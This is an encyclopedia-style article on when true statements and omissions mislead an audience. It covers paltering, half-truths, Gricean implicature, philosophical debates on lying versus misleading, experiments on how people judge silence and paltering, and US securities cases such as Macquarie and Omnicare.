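# Honesty norms for public communicators: when leaving something out misleads an audience

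## Lying, misleading and leaving things out

Honesty norms for public communicators are the standards people use to judge whether journalists, scientists, officials, companies and authors have been truthful with their audience. The simplest standard forbids telling the public something one believes to be false. Most disputes, however, are about communication in which every sentence is true. A writer can still leave readers with a false belief by omitting a fact, emphasizing the reassuring parts of a record or keeping quiet about her own opinion. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists have named several ways of doing this, mostly using examples from private conversation.

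Suppose a newspaper columnist lives below an old dam. She has seen water seeping from the foot of the wall, and a retired engineer has told her that this can be a warning sign. She thinks there is perhaps a one in ten chance that the dam will fail within a few years, and she has moved her mother to a flat on higher ground. In a column about the dam, she writes that it has passed its last six inspections and that no inspector has ever ordered a repair. Every sentence in the column is true, but readers finish it thinking that the dam is safe and that the columnist thinks so too.

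The column contains no lie, because *lying* is stating what one believes to be false. She would have lied if she had written something like "I have no worries about the dam". Other words may fit, depending on what she did and why.

If she picked the inspection record because it would make the dam look safer than she thinks it is, the column is a *palter*, a true statement chosen to give a false impression. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the example of Bill Clinton saying "There is no improper relationship" so that people would think there had never been one.

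A *half-truth* is a true statement that misleads because it leaves out something needed to understand it. If the six inspections covered only the gates, and nobody has looked at the foundations since the 1970s, then "passed its last six inspections" is a half-truth. *Deception*, by the Paul Ekman Group, describes a chief executive who reports that the company made twice as much money this year but does not mention that it spent four times as much and lost half its staff.

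*Selective emphasis* means reporting true things in proportions that give a false overall picture, even if no fact is left out. The columnist could do this by mentioning the seepage in half a sentence after nine paragraphs on clean inspections.

*Withholding* means not telling someone something you know or believe. She does this in every version of the column, because she never says she thinks the dam may fail. She also withholds thousands of other beliefs each week, most of which wouldn't interest her readers. A *pure omission* is silence about something that nothing the speaker said depends on. If she had written about the school budget instead, her silence about the dam would have been a pure omission, because a column about school spending can be accurate without mentioning the dam.

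Many palters are also half-truths, but "palter" describes the speaker's purpose and "half-truth" describes the statement, so a careless reporter can print a half-truth without paltering. *Misleading* is the widest term and covers leading someone to a false belief by any means. Authors disagree about whether it has to be deliberate. Many philosophers use "deceive" only for intentional cases and let "mislead" include accidental ones. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks of C. S. Lewis and forms a false belief that she never intended.

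### Why an omission is not a lie on the traditional definition

No definition of lying has universal support. Under the traditional one, a person lies when she makes a statement to someone else that she believes is false, intending them to believe it.

The second condition concerns what the speaker believes, whether or not the belief is true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade is there and the guards arrest him. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied. By the same rule, a columnist who sincerely writes that the dam is sound has not lied, even if it bursts that morning. The third condition allows for a general audience, so a person who publishes a report she believes is false lies to her readers.

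Philosophers have challenged each condition, especially the fourth. In Thomas Carson's example, a student tells a dean that he did not cheat. The student knows that the dean knows he cheated, and that the dean punishes only students who confess. He expects nobody to believe him, but Carson still calls his denial a lie. This dispute does not affect omissions, because both sides require a statement. Carson argues in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* that all the reasonable definitions of lying require an insincere statement.

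So the traditional definition leaves no room for a "lie of omission", because someone who keeps silent has made no statement and the first condition fails. Cases where people have agreed that silence will stand for certain words are an apparent exception. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror, Eric Luis Meza, stayed silent and kept his hand down when the court questioned the panel. The court took his silence to mean "no", and he was convicted of perjury. Chernak, Dietrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lying by Omission*, describe a similar device, the "warrant canary". An internet company announces each day that it has received no secret government order for its customers' data. On the day such an order arrives, it announces nothing, and people who follow the notices understand why. Similarly, if the columnist had promised to print every Friday a list of all the local hazards that worried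 her, leaving out the dam would have amounted to saying that it did not worry her, and she would have lied by commission. Fallis (2018), in *Lying and omissions*, accepts that not speaking may be lying in contexts where people can construe it as a communication.

Paul Ekman, an American psychologist known for his research on detecting lies, does not restrict lying to statements. In the Paul Ekman Group's *The common lies of concealment and falsification*, he defines a lie as a deliberate attempt to mislead someone who has not been warned and has not asked to be misled. The two main ways of lying are concealing and falsifying. Ekman counts a husband who sleeps with his wife's best friend and keeps quiet about it as a liar, even though he has told his wife nothing false. Ekman would not call him a liar if the couple had agreed to conceal affairs unless one of them asked.

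His reason is that the motive is the same whichever technique the liar uses. But Ekman (1996), in *Why Don't We Catch Liars?*, adds that concealment is a lie only if there is an expectation that the information will be revealed. A job application that asks for all previous employers creates that expectation, so leaving out the employer who fired you is a lie. In personal relationships, he concedes, the two parties may disagree about whether there was any obligation to reveal the information. The columnist and her readers could disagree in the same way. They may expect her to mention anything about the dam that frightens her, while she may think that a column on the inspection record only has to cover that record.

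Part of this dispute is about what "lie" means. Ekman treats lying and intentional deception as the same thing, but someone who keeps "lie" for insincere statements can still call the husband's silence deceptive. The narrower usage has the practical advantage of giving different acts different names. In *Artful Paltering in Negotiation*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues need names for three things the seller of a car with a faulty transmission might do: claim that the transmission works well, fail to mention the fault, or palter. They call failing to mention the fault "lying by omission", a loose use of "lying" that the traditional definition excludes.

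### How a true answer produces a false belief

The standard account of how people convey more than they say comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that conversation is normally cooperative, with each speaker contributing what its purpose requires at that point. He divided this Cooperative Principle into maxims under four headings. The maxims of Quality are "Do not say what you believe to be false" and "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence". The main maxim of Quantity is to be as informative as the exchange currently requires. For example, if a mechanic mending a car needs four screws, a helper should hand over four, not two. The other two headings cover relevance and clarity.

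Listeners assume that speakers follow these maxims, so they draw conclusions that go beyond the words. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way an *implicature*. For example, a stranded driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open, but the driver takes him to believe that it is, or may be, because the remark would be beside the point if the passer-by thought it was shut. The passer-by can cancel the implicature without contradicting himself by adding that he does not know whether the garage is open, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) explains.

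The same machinery lets a speaker mislead with a true sentence. The encyclopedia's entry on lying borrows its example from the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay. John and Mary are dating, and Valentino is Mary's ex-boyfriend. John asks, "Have you seen Valentino this week?" Mary answers, "Valentino's been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks." He has indeed been sick. Mary also had a date with him the night before. John's reasoning, if he spelled it out on Grice's pattern, would go like this:

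1. I asked a yes-or-no question, and Mary replied with a fact about Valentino's health.
2. I have no reason to think she is being uncooperative, so that fact must bear on my question and must tell me as much as I need.
3. It bears on my question if the illness kept the two of them apart.
4. If she had seen him, "yes" would have been shorter and would have told me more. She did not say it.
5. She can tell that I will reason this way, and she has done nothing to stop me.
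6. So she means that she has not seen him.

John reasons well but reaches a false conclusion because the assumption in step 2 is wrong. Mary has followed both maxims of Quality but quietly broken the maxim of Quantity. Grice observed that a speaker who quietly violates a maxim will in some cases be liable to mislead. On his account, the implicature arises even if Mary is not cooperating, as long as John may presume she is. Her sentence depends on the omission to mislead, since adding "but I saw him last night" would have removed the implicature. Some authors who build on Grice would say Mary lied, because they count implicating what one believes to be false as lying. On the traditional definition she paltered, but whether that makes her conduct any better is a moral question that the definitions do not settle.

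Mary could also have declined to answer. Grice allowed that speakers may opt out of a maxim openly, for instance by saying that their lips are sealed. "I'd rather not talk about Valentino" would have withheld the date just as completely. John might have become suspicious, but he would not have had a false answer to rely on. Similarly, the columnist could write that she has doubts about the dam that she is not ready to discuss.

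How much a writer needs to include depends on what readers take the piece to be for. Grice's maxim of Quantity is to give as much information as the exchange requires, and in Mary's case John's question determines how much that is. A columnist isn't answering a particular person's question, and Grice himself doubted that a model of two people working on a joint task fitted cases such as letter writing. Readers of a column have to judge from its headline and genre how much information to expect. If the headline is "Is our dam safe?", they can fairly assume that the columnist is passing on the most important things she knows. They would have less reason to assume this if she cited the same inspection record in a piece about the dam's centenary.

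### False beliefs about the world and about the author

In another of Grice's examples, the listener draws a different kind of conclusion, one about what the speaker knows. Two people are planning a holiday in France, and one of them wants to visit a friend on the way. He asks where the friend lives, and the other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." Both know this is too vague to be useful. The best explanation is that she cannot be more precise without guessing, so he concludes that she does not know the town. If she knows the address and is hiding it, her answer is true but leaves him with a false belief about what she knows.

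The dam column can give readers both a false belief about the world, that the dam is safe, and a false belief about the columnist's mind, that she thinks it is safe. If the engineer was wrong and the dam is sound, readers are right about the dam but still wrong about the columnist, who has moved her mother out of its path. If she sincerely believes the dam is safe when it is about to give way, readers who trust her are right about what she thinks but wrong about the dam. The two beliefs are also connected, because a reader who respects her judgement will treat her apparent calm as further evidence that the dam is safe.

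Philosophers encountered this distinction when they tested the traditional definition of lying. A crime boss named Maximilian suspects that his henchman Alessandro is an informant, and tells him, "There are no informants in my organization." Maximilian does not expect Alessandro to believe this, but wants him to think that Maximilian does. The traditional definition does not count the statement as a lie because it requires the speaker to intend the listener to believe what is said. Bernard Williams and others therefore rewrote the definition so that the liar's essential aim is to deceive people about what he believes. On this view, a writer can deceive her audience about her own opinion even when her facts are correct. Because readers will draw different conclusions about that opinion, one proposal for public writers is to consider what a reasonable reader would infer about both the world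 and the author.

When journalists, officials, scientists or companies are accused of leaving something out, one recurring question is when an omission misleads. A half-truth misleads by definition, because what it says gives a false impression without the missing fact. Pure omissions are harder to judge, because they may leave readers ignorant without giving them a false belief. Not knowing the capital of Estonia, for example, is different from thinking it is Riga. In 1977, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted it as deception to keep someone from acquiring a true belief, and also to let a false belief stand, as when a friend reads that your chief executive resigned for his health and you say nothing, though you know the board forced him out. Critics reply that keeping people from a true belief leaves them ignorant but doesn't deceive them.

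The other question is when a communicator owes the audience a belief, whether or not silence would mislead anyone. It matters most for *action-relevant beliefs*, which would change what a person does, and especially for those the communicator is already acting on. One example is the columnist's belief that there is one chance in ten that the dam will fail. She holds it firmly enough to move her mother, yet she may feel that it is too poorly supported to print, and Grice's second maxim of Quality seems to justify leaving it out. But that maxim applies to the claim that the dam will fail. She has excellent evidence that she thinks there is one chance in ten, and she can say so and add what she saw and what the engineer told her. *Candour* here means telling an audience what one believes, how confidently and for what reasons. It requires more of her than avoiding falsehoods, and it remains open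 whether her readers have a right to it and whether the answer would change if she were the county's engineer or the owner of the dam.

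## A doctor's true sentence and a shop owner's silence

A dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him the day before, when he was healthy, but knows that he died soon afterwards. She wants to spare the woman the news and can reply "He's fine" or "I saw him yesterday and he was fine." The philosopher Jennifer Saul discussed this case in her 2012 book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, and other philosophers have since used it to ask whether it is better to mislead with the truth than to lie.

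"He's fine" is a lie. The longer reply is a palter, meant to make the woman conclude that her son is alive. *The Lying-Misleading Distinction* (Viebahn, 2021) describes a common test for telling the two apart. If a colleague later accuses the doctor of lying, she can consistently answer that she only reported how the son was when she saw him, but only if she gave the longer reply. Viebahn notes that neither reply would help her if the colleague accused her of trying to deceive.

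Viebahn reports that most people think the longer reply is morally better. Whether they are right matters for public communicators. If paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, is less wrong than lying, a press officer who is careful to say only true things deserves some credit, but none otherwise.

### Whether the true sentence is better

One argument for the longer reply is that the woman shares responsibility if it misleads her. She only has to believe "He's fine", but to be misled by the longer reply she has to infer how her son is today from how he was yesterday, and she could have noticed the gap. The American philosopher Jonathan Adler discussed the hearer's share of responsibility in a 1997 paper, but his account of conversation also supports an objection to the argument. Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, draws on Adler and Saul to reject it. He argues that hearers have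 to assume a speaker is cooperating, so the woman's inference was not an optional step taken at her own risk. Nor does a harm generally become less bad because the victim had some part in it. Saul compares a careful and a reckless victim of the same crime, and points out that although the reckless one took a foolish risk, the criminal behaved no better towards him.

Leth (2022), in *Lying and Misleading in Context*, also holds speakers responsible for what hearers take them to convey. He suspects that people value the distinction between lying and misleading mainly because it lets them cause false beliefs without telling lies, and suggests that an open defence of lying might be more honourable.

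Webber thinks the longer reply is better for a different reason, which has to do with credibility. He separates trust in what a person asserts from trust in what she implies. Once people catch a speaker lying, they have reason to doubt both, because the implications of a false statement are unreliable too. If they catch her misleading, they have reason to doubt only her implications, and they can still get information from her by asking a direct question that makes her assert the answer.

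Webber's example is a British television interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked Michael Howard, who had recently been Home Secretary, the same yes-or-no question twelve times. Howard kept talking as if the answer were "no" but would not say "no". Webber thinks this may have raised Howard's credibility in assertion, because viewers saw that he would rather look evasive than state a falsehood. Society needs informants it can question, so Webber thinks it has good reason to condemn lying more harshly than misleading, and that each of us has good reason to mislead rather than lie.

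Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, replies that wider damage to credibility does not make an act worse. Anyone who kills with a Luger kills with a gun, and not everyone who kills with a gun uses a Luger, but killing with another gun is no less wicked. Webber's argument also depends on people discovering the deception and being able to ask again. The dying woman will do neither, and few newspaper readers ever get to ask a columnist the simple question that would force a choice between a lie and the truth.

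Saul concludes that the doctor's true but misleading reply is morally no better than a lie. In Barber's reconstruction, she argues that if the difference between lying and misleading matters, it must be because of the outcome, the motive or the method. The doctor's motive is the same whichever reply she gives, and so is the outcome, because the woman dies believing that her son is alive. That leaves the method, which Saul thinks matters no more than whether an attacker uses a knife or a gun. She says someone with a good enough reason to deceive should "just go ahead and lie". She allows two exceptions. Lying under oath can be worse than misleading under oath, and people who wrongly believe that lying is worse may reveal something bad about their character if they lie anyway. Lycan, in *The morality of deception*, agrees with her on the main point, finding no good argument that a plain lie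 is, other things being equal, morally worse than deceiving by implicature.

The doctor's kindness makes the case hard to generalize from. In one experiment in *Selective (dis)honesty* (2025), participants rated the moral character of people who gave feedback. The average rating was 5.21 for someone who was overly positive with everybody and 4.77 for someone who was honest with everybody. If people think this well of kind falsehoods, their intuitions about the doctor may depend more on her motive than on her wording. We would then learn little from those intuitions about a company that words its statements carefully for its own benefit.

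### Barber's alternative: dishonest communication

Barber thinks that both camps have drawn the line in the wrong place. He accepts Saul's view that stating a falsehood and insinuating it are morally alike, but he thinks the method sometimes matters. For example, it matters whether you get a neighbour's rarely used bicycle by asking for it or by stealing it. Theft abuses the practice of ownership, which works only if people respect the rule that property changes hands with permission. Montaigne, Kant and, more recently, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin have similarly objected that a liar abuses the practice of communication, through which people get to know one another's minds.

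Shiffrin reserves this objection for lies, partly because explicit words have a precision and authority that hints lack. Insinuation also leaves room for denial later, which might make a lie seem more brazen. Barber answers by comparing two shoplifters, one who disables the security tag and one who drops goods into his bag as if carelessly, so that he can claim a mistake if a guard stops him. The second is just as much a thief, though his theft is harder to prove.

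Barber therefore proposes a category that is wider than lying and narrower than deception. *Communicative dishonesty* is expressing something one knows to be untrue, whether by stating it or by hinting at it. A speaker expresses something, in his sense, only if she intends her audience to recognize that she is conveying it. If you wanted a neighbour to believe, falsely, that there are foxes in the area, you could tell him you saw some last night, remark "I never realised we have foxes", or scatter his rubbish over his lawn while he sleeps. All of these would be attempts to deceive him. Only the two remarks would be dishonest in Barber's sense, because you would want him to see that you were telling him about foxes, whereas the rubbish trick works only if he has no idea that a person is behind it.

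By this test the doctor's longer reply is dishonest. The woman asked how her son is, and the doctor wants her to take the sentence as an answer. The result is less simple for one of Adler's examples. Larry asks Mark where Laura is, not knowing that she and Mark have just separated. Mark truthfully replies that she is away on business. Adler thinks a tactful evasion like this is less objectionable than a lie. Barber thinks it depends on how Mark understood the question. If he heard Larry asking whether everything was all right, he dishonestly hinted that it was. If he heard a plain question about where Laura was, he answered it honestly and let Larry keep a mistaken assumption, which Barber regards as reasonable.

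Barber wants political journalists to use his category. In December 2017, President Donald Trump wrote that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand used to come to his office "begging" for campaign contributions and "would do anything for them". Barber reads this as a sexual insinuation. When reporters asked about it, the president's spokesperson replied that Trump was not alleging anything. Barber recommends that reporters include the evidence for the insinuation in their question, so that denying it is embarrassing.

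His category covers only some omissions. The columnist who wrote only about the dam's clean inspections was dishonest if she wanted readers to think she was telling them the dam is safe. If she merely knew that some of them would assume so, she is closer to Mark giving a plain answer to a plain question. Barber's definition depends on what she intended, so outsiders would have trouble telling which case hers is.

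### Deceiving and not telling

The doctor could also have avoided answering, perhaps by telling the woman to rest. Lycan's other claim is that there is "a large and principled break" between lying or misleading and merely not revealing something one knows. He is arguing against a common way of talking, which puts lying, misleading, concealing facts, withholding information and failing to disclose it on one scale, each a little less deceptive and a little less wrong than the last. He accepts that people can deceive by keeping silent in some contexts, and that silence is sometimes wrong in others.

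Lycan pays special attention to questions and answers, and the dying woman's question shows why drawing a line there would be principled. As in the Valentino example, declining to answer would leave the woman ignorant but not deceived, and she could still ask a nurse. Because silence would not have deceived her, it would have served the doctor's purpose badly. A mother who asks whether her son is well and gets no answer is likely to fear the worst.

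*Lies by Omission*, an essay by the user Fernand0 on the online forum LessWrong, treats hiding information much more strictly. The author first claimed that not telling is lying, but withdrew this after readers objected. The revised version still maintains that "Technically, I wasn't lying" is never a relevant defence. In its main example, Bob doesn't want his wife Alice to have his bank login, and he knows she would insist on having it. In one version he tells her, falsely, that the bank identifies him by his fingerprint. In another, she happens to see him unlock his phone with a finger and assumes that his bank works the same way, and he doesn't correct her. The author holds that Bob gets his way in both versions by disregarding Alice's wishes, and that in the second he was just lucky not to need a lie.

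This contradicts Lycan less than it may seem to, since Lycan could probably accept the fingerprint case as deception by silence. Bob knows about Alice's mistake and relies on it. The essay also allows people to keep some secrets, so Bob may keep his login from an acquaintance without saying anything. Its objection is to secrecy in marriages and similar relationships, where each person has implicitly agreed to take the other's wishes into account. The disagreement is over the defence "I only kept quiet", which carries considerable weight under Lycan's break and none in the essay.

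Several readers of the essay defended something like Lycan's position. One pointed out that nobody can pass on everything that might matter to others, so if leaving things out were lying, no one could avoid lying. Another observed that people who hear "I lied to Bob about my bank credentials" will assume Bob was given false ones, so calling silence a lie misleads them about what happened.

A reader more sympathetic to the author applied the distinction between ignorance and false belief. Bob's silence about his login leaves Alice merely ignorant. But if her boyfriend Charles is sleeping with someone else and she is convinced he isn't, his silence preserves a belief he knows is false. Public silence can do either. The columnist's silence does less harm to people who have never thought about the dam than to people who already believe it is safe.

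### Bob and the paint

These arguments rest on the intuitions of the people making them. Chernak and colleagues ran five experiments with U.S. adults recruited online to find out how ordinary speakers classify silence. In most of them, Mary and Bob own a shop together. In the first, Mary asks Bob to tell her when they are running short of lime-green paint so that they can buy more. Bob does not want to buy more. When he sees that the paint is running low, he either tells Mary that they have plenty or says nothing to her.

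The researchers had 105 people each read one version, then asked them, "Did Bob lie to Mary?" Of those who read about the false statement, 92% said yes. Of those who read about the silence, 58% said yes, which is not statistically different from 50% in a group of about fifty. Chernak and colleagues suspected that some participants had assumed the owners had an unspoken agreement, so that Bob, by staying silent, was reporting that there was enough paint.

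They therefore spelled out the agreement in the second experiment. Bob explicitly agreed or refused to be responsible for telling Mary about the paint, and in both versions he later kept quiet. 85% of participants called him a liar when he had agreed, compared with 41% when he had refused. Chernak and colleagues nevertheless regard this experiment as inconclusive, because if Bob never meant to tell Mary, he may have lied when he agreed to. Participants could have been condemning his promise rather than his silence.

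Another weakness of yes-or-no questions is that a participant who thinks Bob behaved badly can show it only by answering yes. So the third experiment returned to the original story and let people tick as many descriptions as they liked. Of those who read about the silence, only 6% ticked that Bob had "lied", while 96% ticked that he had withheld information and 25% that he had misled Mary. Of those who read about the false statement, 83% still ticked "lied". Chernak and colleagues conjecture that people who call an omission a lie do so "for lack of a better word". Most people did not call the silence misleading either, which is roughly where Lycan would put his break.

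The fourth experiment, with 210 participants, tested whether people judge silence more harshly when more is at stake. Mary asked Bob to tell her either when the paint was running low or if it tested positive for toxins, so that they could take it off the shelves. Participants rated the toxic paint as clearly more serious. When Bob stayed silent, 14% ticked "lied" for the low stock and 25% for the toxins. The difference was not statistically significant, but with about fifty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. For false statements, the shares were 91% and 96%. The fifth experiment, with 616 participants and six different conversations between Mary and Bob, had similar results, with 15% calling the silence a lie and 87% calling the false statement one.

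All of these questions were about which words fit. Someone who won't call Bob a liar can still think that hiding a toxin test is far worse than many lies, and the experiments did not test for that view.

Bob's agreement made the largest difference within a single experiment of all the things Chernak and colleagues varied while keeping him silent. The evidence is one study of 105 people that used the yes-or-no question, and the researchers never repeated it with the list of descriptions. Some of the 85% were probably expressing disapproval rather than classifying the act. Even so, the disapproval depended on his agreement. Bob stayed silent about the paint in both versions, but participants were about twice as likely to call him a liar if he had agreed to tell Mary.

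### Paltering in negotiations

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) examines how people judge a palter and how it helps or harms the person who uses it. In one experiment, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice needed a mechanic because it would not start. A buyer asked whether the car had ever had problems. Half the sellers could tell the truth or lie ("This car has never had problems"). The other half could tell the truth or palter by describing how smoothly the car drove and how well it had started in freezing weather. The lie gave sellers an 80% chance of a one-dollar bonus, compared with 60% for the palter and 30% for the truth. Even so, 71% of those who could palter did so, while only 55% of those who could lie did. The sellers also rated the palter as much more ethical than the lie.

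The researchers then tested paltering face to face. Eighty students each played the owner of a piece of land worth far more for commercial building than for housing, and negotiated with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The buyer planned to build commercially and, when asked about this, told the truth, lied, or gave a true but misleading reply such as "We have only ever developed residential property before". Sellers who heard the truth were willing to accept $53.6 million on average, compared with $46.5 million for those who heard the palter and $45.2 million for those who heard the lie, so the palter worked about as well as the lie.

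At that point the sellers trusted all the buyers about equally. After the researchers revealed the buyers' real plans, sellers rated truthful buyers 6.0 for honesty on a seven-point scale, palterers 3.0 and liars 2.3. Their trust fell by 1.9 points for palterers and 2.2 for liars, and they became much less willing to negotiate with either again.

An online version with 155 people produced the same pattern. Participants rated the palterer and the liar as about equally unethical, and both as worse than the honest buyer. FORRT's *Artful paltering*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of this study, which also found no significant difference between palterers and liars. It comes from *Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023), a collection of 176 replications by students on a graduate methods course, 49% of which were judged successful.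 The repeat is reassuring, but failing to find a difference does not show that people see palterers and liars as equal. In the face-to-face study, liars scored somewhat lower for honesty, and eighty participants were too few to tell whether that gap was real.

People who palter judge the act more kindly than the people they mislead. Rogers and colleagues asked 258 people to imagine being either a seller who paltered about a car's engine or the buyer who found out afterwards. On a seven-point index of honesty and trustworthiness, the sellers rated themselves 3.4 and the buyers rated them 2.5. The researchers then told some buyers to palter and others to be honest, and had 98 pairs negotiate over land in an online chat. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, while their counterparts, once they knew the truth, rated it at 2.8.

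This second comparison is less clear than it looks, because buyers told to be honest also rated themselves higher than their counterparts did, at 6.1 against 4.6, and about half of them had not been honest. Everyone seems to flatter themselves somewhat, and the evidence that palterers do it more was only marginally significant. Palterers who reached a deal earned 16% more than the buyers told to be honest, but 15% of the palterers' negotiations broke down, against 2% of the others', and the advantage disappeared once the researchers counted the failed negotiations.

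In the last study, 255 people imagined paltering about the car's engine. For some, the buyer had asked directly whether the engine had problems. For the others, the buyer had only mentioned assuming that it did and had asked about dents. Those asked directly judged themselves less ethical (2.7 against 3.4) and felt more obliged to disclose the fault (5.4 against 5.0). This agrees with the shop experiment in one respect. People feel a stronger duty to provide information when someone has asked them for it, much as people judged Bob more severely once he had agreed to report.

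Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course. About half (52%) reported paltering in some or most of their negotiations, and 21% reported lying that often. This survey needs more caution than the experiments because Francesca Gino, a co-author and former Harvard professor, reportedly helped collect its data. Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, has alleged that several of her papers contain fraudulent data, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about who collected this paper's data, three of her four co-authors said the executives' survey was the only part for which she helped collect data. The fourth did not know.

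### From two people to a mass audience

Both sets of experiments involve people dealing directly with each other. Mary asked Bob for a particular piece of information, and in the second experiment he told her plainly whether he would provide it. A columnist usually hasn't been asked for specific information, and she has neither agreed nor refused to provide it. The nearest equivalent is the first paint experiment, in which Mary makes her request and the story does not mention Bob's reply. People split almost evenly over whether his silence was a lie. A columnist's readers may well split similarly, with some taking her job title as a promise to warn them and others thinking she promised only to write accurately about her chosen subject.

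Bob also had only one fact to share, and he withheld it because he didn't want more paint. Public writers leave out nearly everything they know, mostly for lack of space, and outsiders can seldom tell which omissions are innocent and which are self-serving. Participants in the paltering experiments could tell because the researchers revealed the truth to them. Newspaper readers may never learn what the writer knew, and if they do, she can say she thought it was unimportant.

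Negotiators expect the other side to look after its own interests, and a buyer who hears a vague answer can press for a better one. People who read a health notice or a newspaper tend to assume the writer is trying to help them, so they have less reason to check. They might therefore react more angrily than a land seller would if they discovered a palter. But each reader may have lost very little, and many will never hear about it. Rogers and colleagues, whose experiments covered only single negotiations, suspect that paltering is particularly common in politics and call for research on it there.

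*Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy* (2026) reports experiments in which participants were less tolerant of a fictional politician's attempts to incite the public when he was lying. But the experiments compared lies with true statements, so the results don't show how people would judge a politician who knowingly withheld something important.

The shop experiment suggests that a public writer could make clear in advance what her job is, as Bob did when he refused. The columnist could write that she covers the dam's official inspections and leaves judgements about its safety to engineers. Readers who saw this would have less reason to take her silence for reassurance. But a notice in one week's column reaches only that week's readers, whereas Mary heard Bob's refusal in person.

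## Company statements to investors: when the law treats an omission as misleading

In the shop experiments, people were more likely to call Bob a liar if he had agreed to tell Mary about the paint. A US company that sells shares to the public is in a similar position to Bob after he agreed, because the law requires it to report regularly to investors. But in 2024 the US Supreme Court decided that investors cannot sue under the best-known rule against securities fraud over silence alone, even about something the company had to report. They also have to point to something the company said.

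Rule 10b-5(b) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, appears in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* (1948). It prohibits anyone from making an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with buying or selling shares, bonds and other securities. It also prohibits leaving out a material fact if the statements made would be misleading without it. A fact is *material* if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors who sue under the rule must also show that the defendant meant to deceive them or was at least reckless.

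### Macquarie and the limit on sulfur

The Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) concerned a company whose subsidiary stored liquids in terminals, including petroleum, chemicals and No. 6 fuel oil, a refining byproduct that typically contains close to 3% sulfur. In 2016 the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency, adopted a rule capping the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%.

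Moab Partners, an investor, sued, arguing that Macquarie had hidden that No. 6 fuel oil was the subsidiary's largest single product and faced a near-ban. Moab said Macquarie had a duty to disclose this under Item 303, an SEC regulation requiring companies to describe known trends or uncertainties reasonably likely to have a material effect on their sales or income. The trial court dismissed the case. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, revived it, reasoning that violating Item 303 could support a fraud claim by itself. Other appeals courts had disagreed, so the Supreme Court took up that question.

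Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for a unanimous Court, compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. The half-truth misleads them because it leaves out how much he ate. Rule 10b-5(b) requires people to add whatever facts keep the "statements made" from misleading, so a court must identify a statement before it can ask what was missing from it. Sotomayor contrasted this with section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which expressly makes companies liable for leaving out facts "required to be stated" in the registration statement they file before offering securities. Neither Rule 10b-5(b) nor the statute behind it has similar words.

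Moab and the US government responded that reasonable investors know Item 303 requires companies to disclose known trends, so they take a report that mentions no such trend to mean there is none. The columnist's promised Friday list of local hazards works the same way. This is a good account of how people interpret silence, and Sotomayor did not dispute that investors reason like this. She replied that accepting the argument would leave the words "statements made" in the rule with no effect and turn a rule against fraud into a rule about disclosure. It would also make the extra words in section 11 pointless, because every missing fact that a company had to state would become a half-truth.

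Justice Sotomayor's definition of a pure omission covers only silence in circumstances that give it no particular meaning. Her simplest example was a company that files no discussion of its finances at all. Moab was complaining about something missing from reports that Macquarie did publish, which is closer to a half-truth. In a footnote, the Court declined to decide what counts as "statements made" or when a statement is misleading as a half-truth.

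Companies still have to disclose what Item 303 requires, and the SEC can investigate and prosecute those that don't. People who buy securities can sue under section 11 if the registration statement leaves out a required fact. Investors can also still sue under Rule 10b-5(b) when an omission makes something the company said misleading, as Moab did. In August 2024, in *Moab Partners, L.P. v. Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation*, the Second Circuit ended Moab's claims based on pure omission but let its half-truth claims and several others go ahead.

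Sometimes a duty to speak comes from the relationship between the two sides. The founder of Northern Biomedical Research sold his stake in the company and later sued, complaining that its controlling members had not told him they were considering private-equity financing. In January 2026 the Sixth Circuit, an appeals court covering Michigan and three other states, rejected his securities claims over this silence but allowed him to pursue a claim that it breached the members' fiduciary duties to him, according to Mealey's *6th Circuit Finds Dispute Remains As To Some Claims* (2026).

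### "We believe our conduct is lawful"

A company that does speak may present its view as an opinion. Omnicare, which provided pharmacy services to nursing-home residents, accepted rebates from drug manufacturers. In the registration statement for a share offering, it wrote that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued, alleging that the rebates were illegal kickbacks. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued Omnicare under section 11, which does not require proof of intent to deceive. They did not claim that Omnicare's stated belief was insincere.

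Justice Elena Kagan's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) first held that a sincere opinion that turns out to be wrong is not an untrue statement of fact. "I think the coffee is hot" does not express the certainty that "The coffee is hot" does. If a chief executive says she believes her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, her statement is true even if a rival has just overtaken them without her knowledge, because she does believe it.

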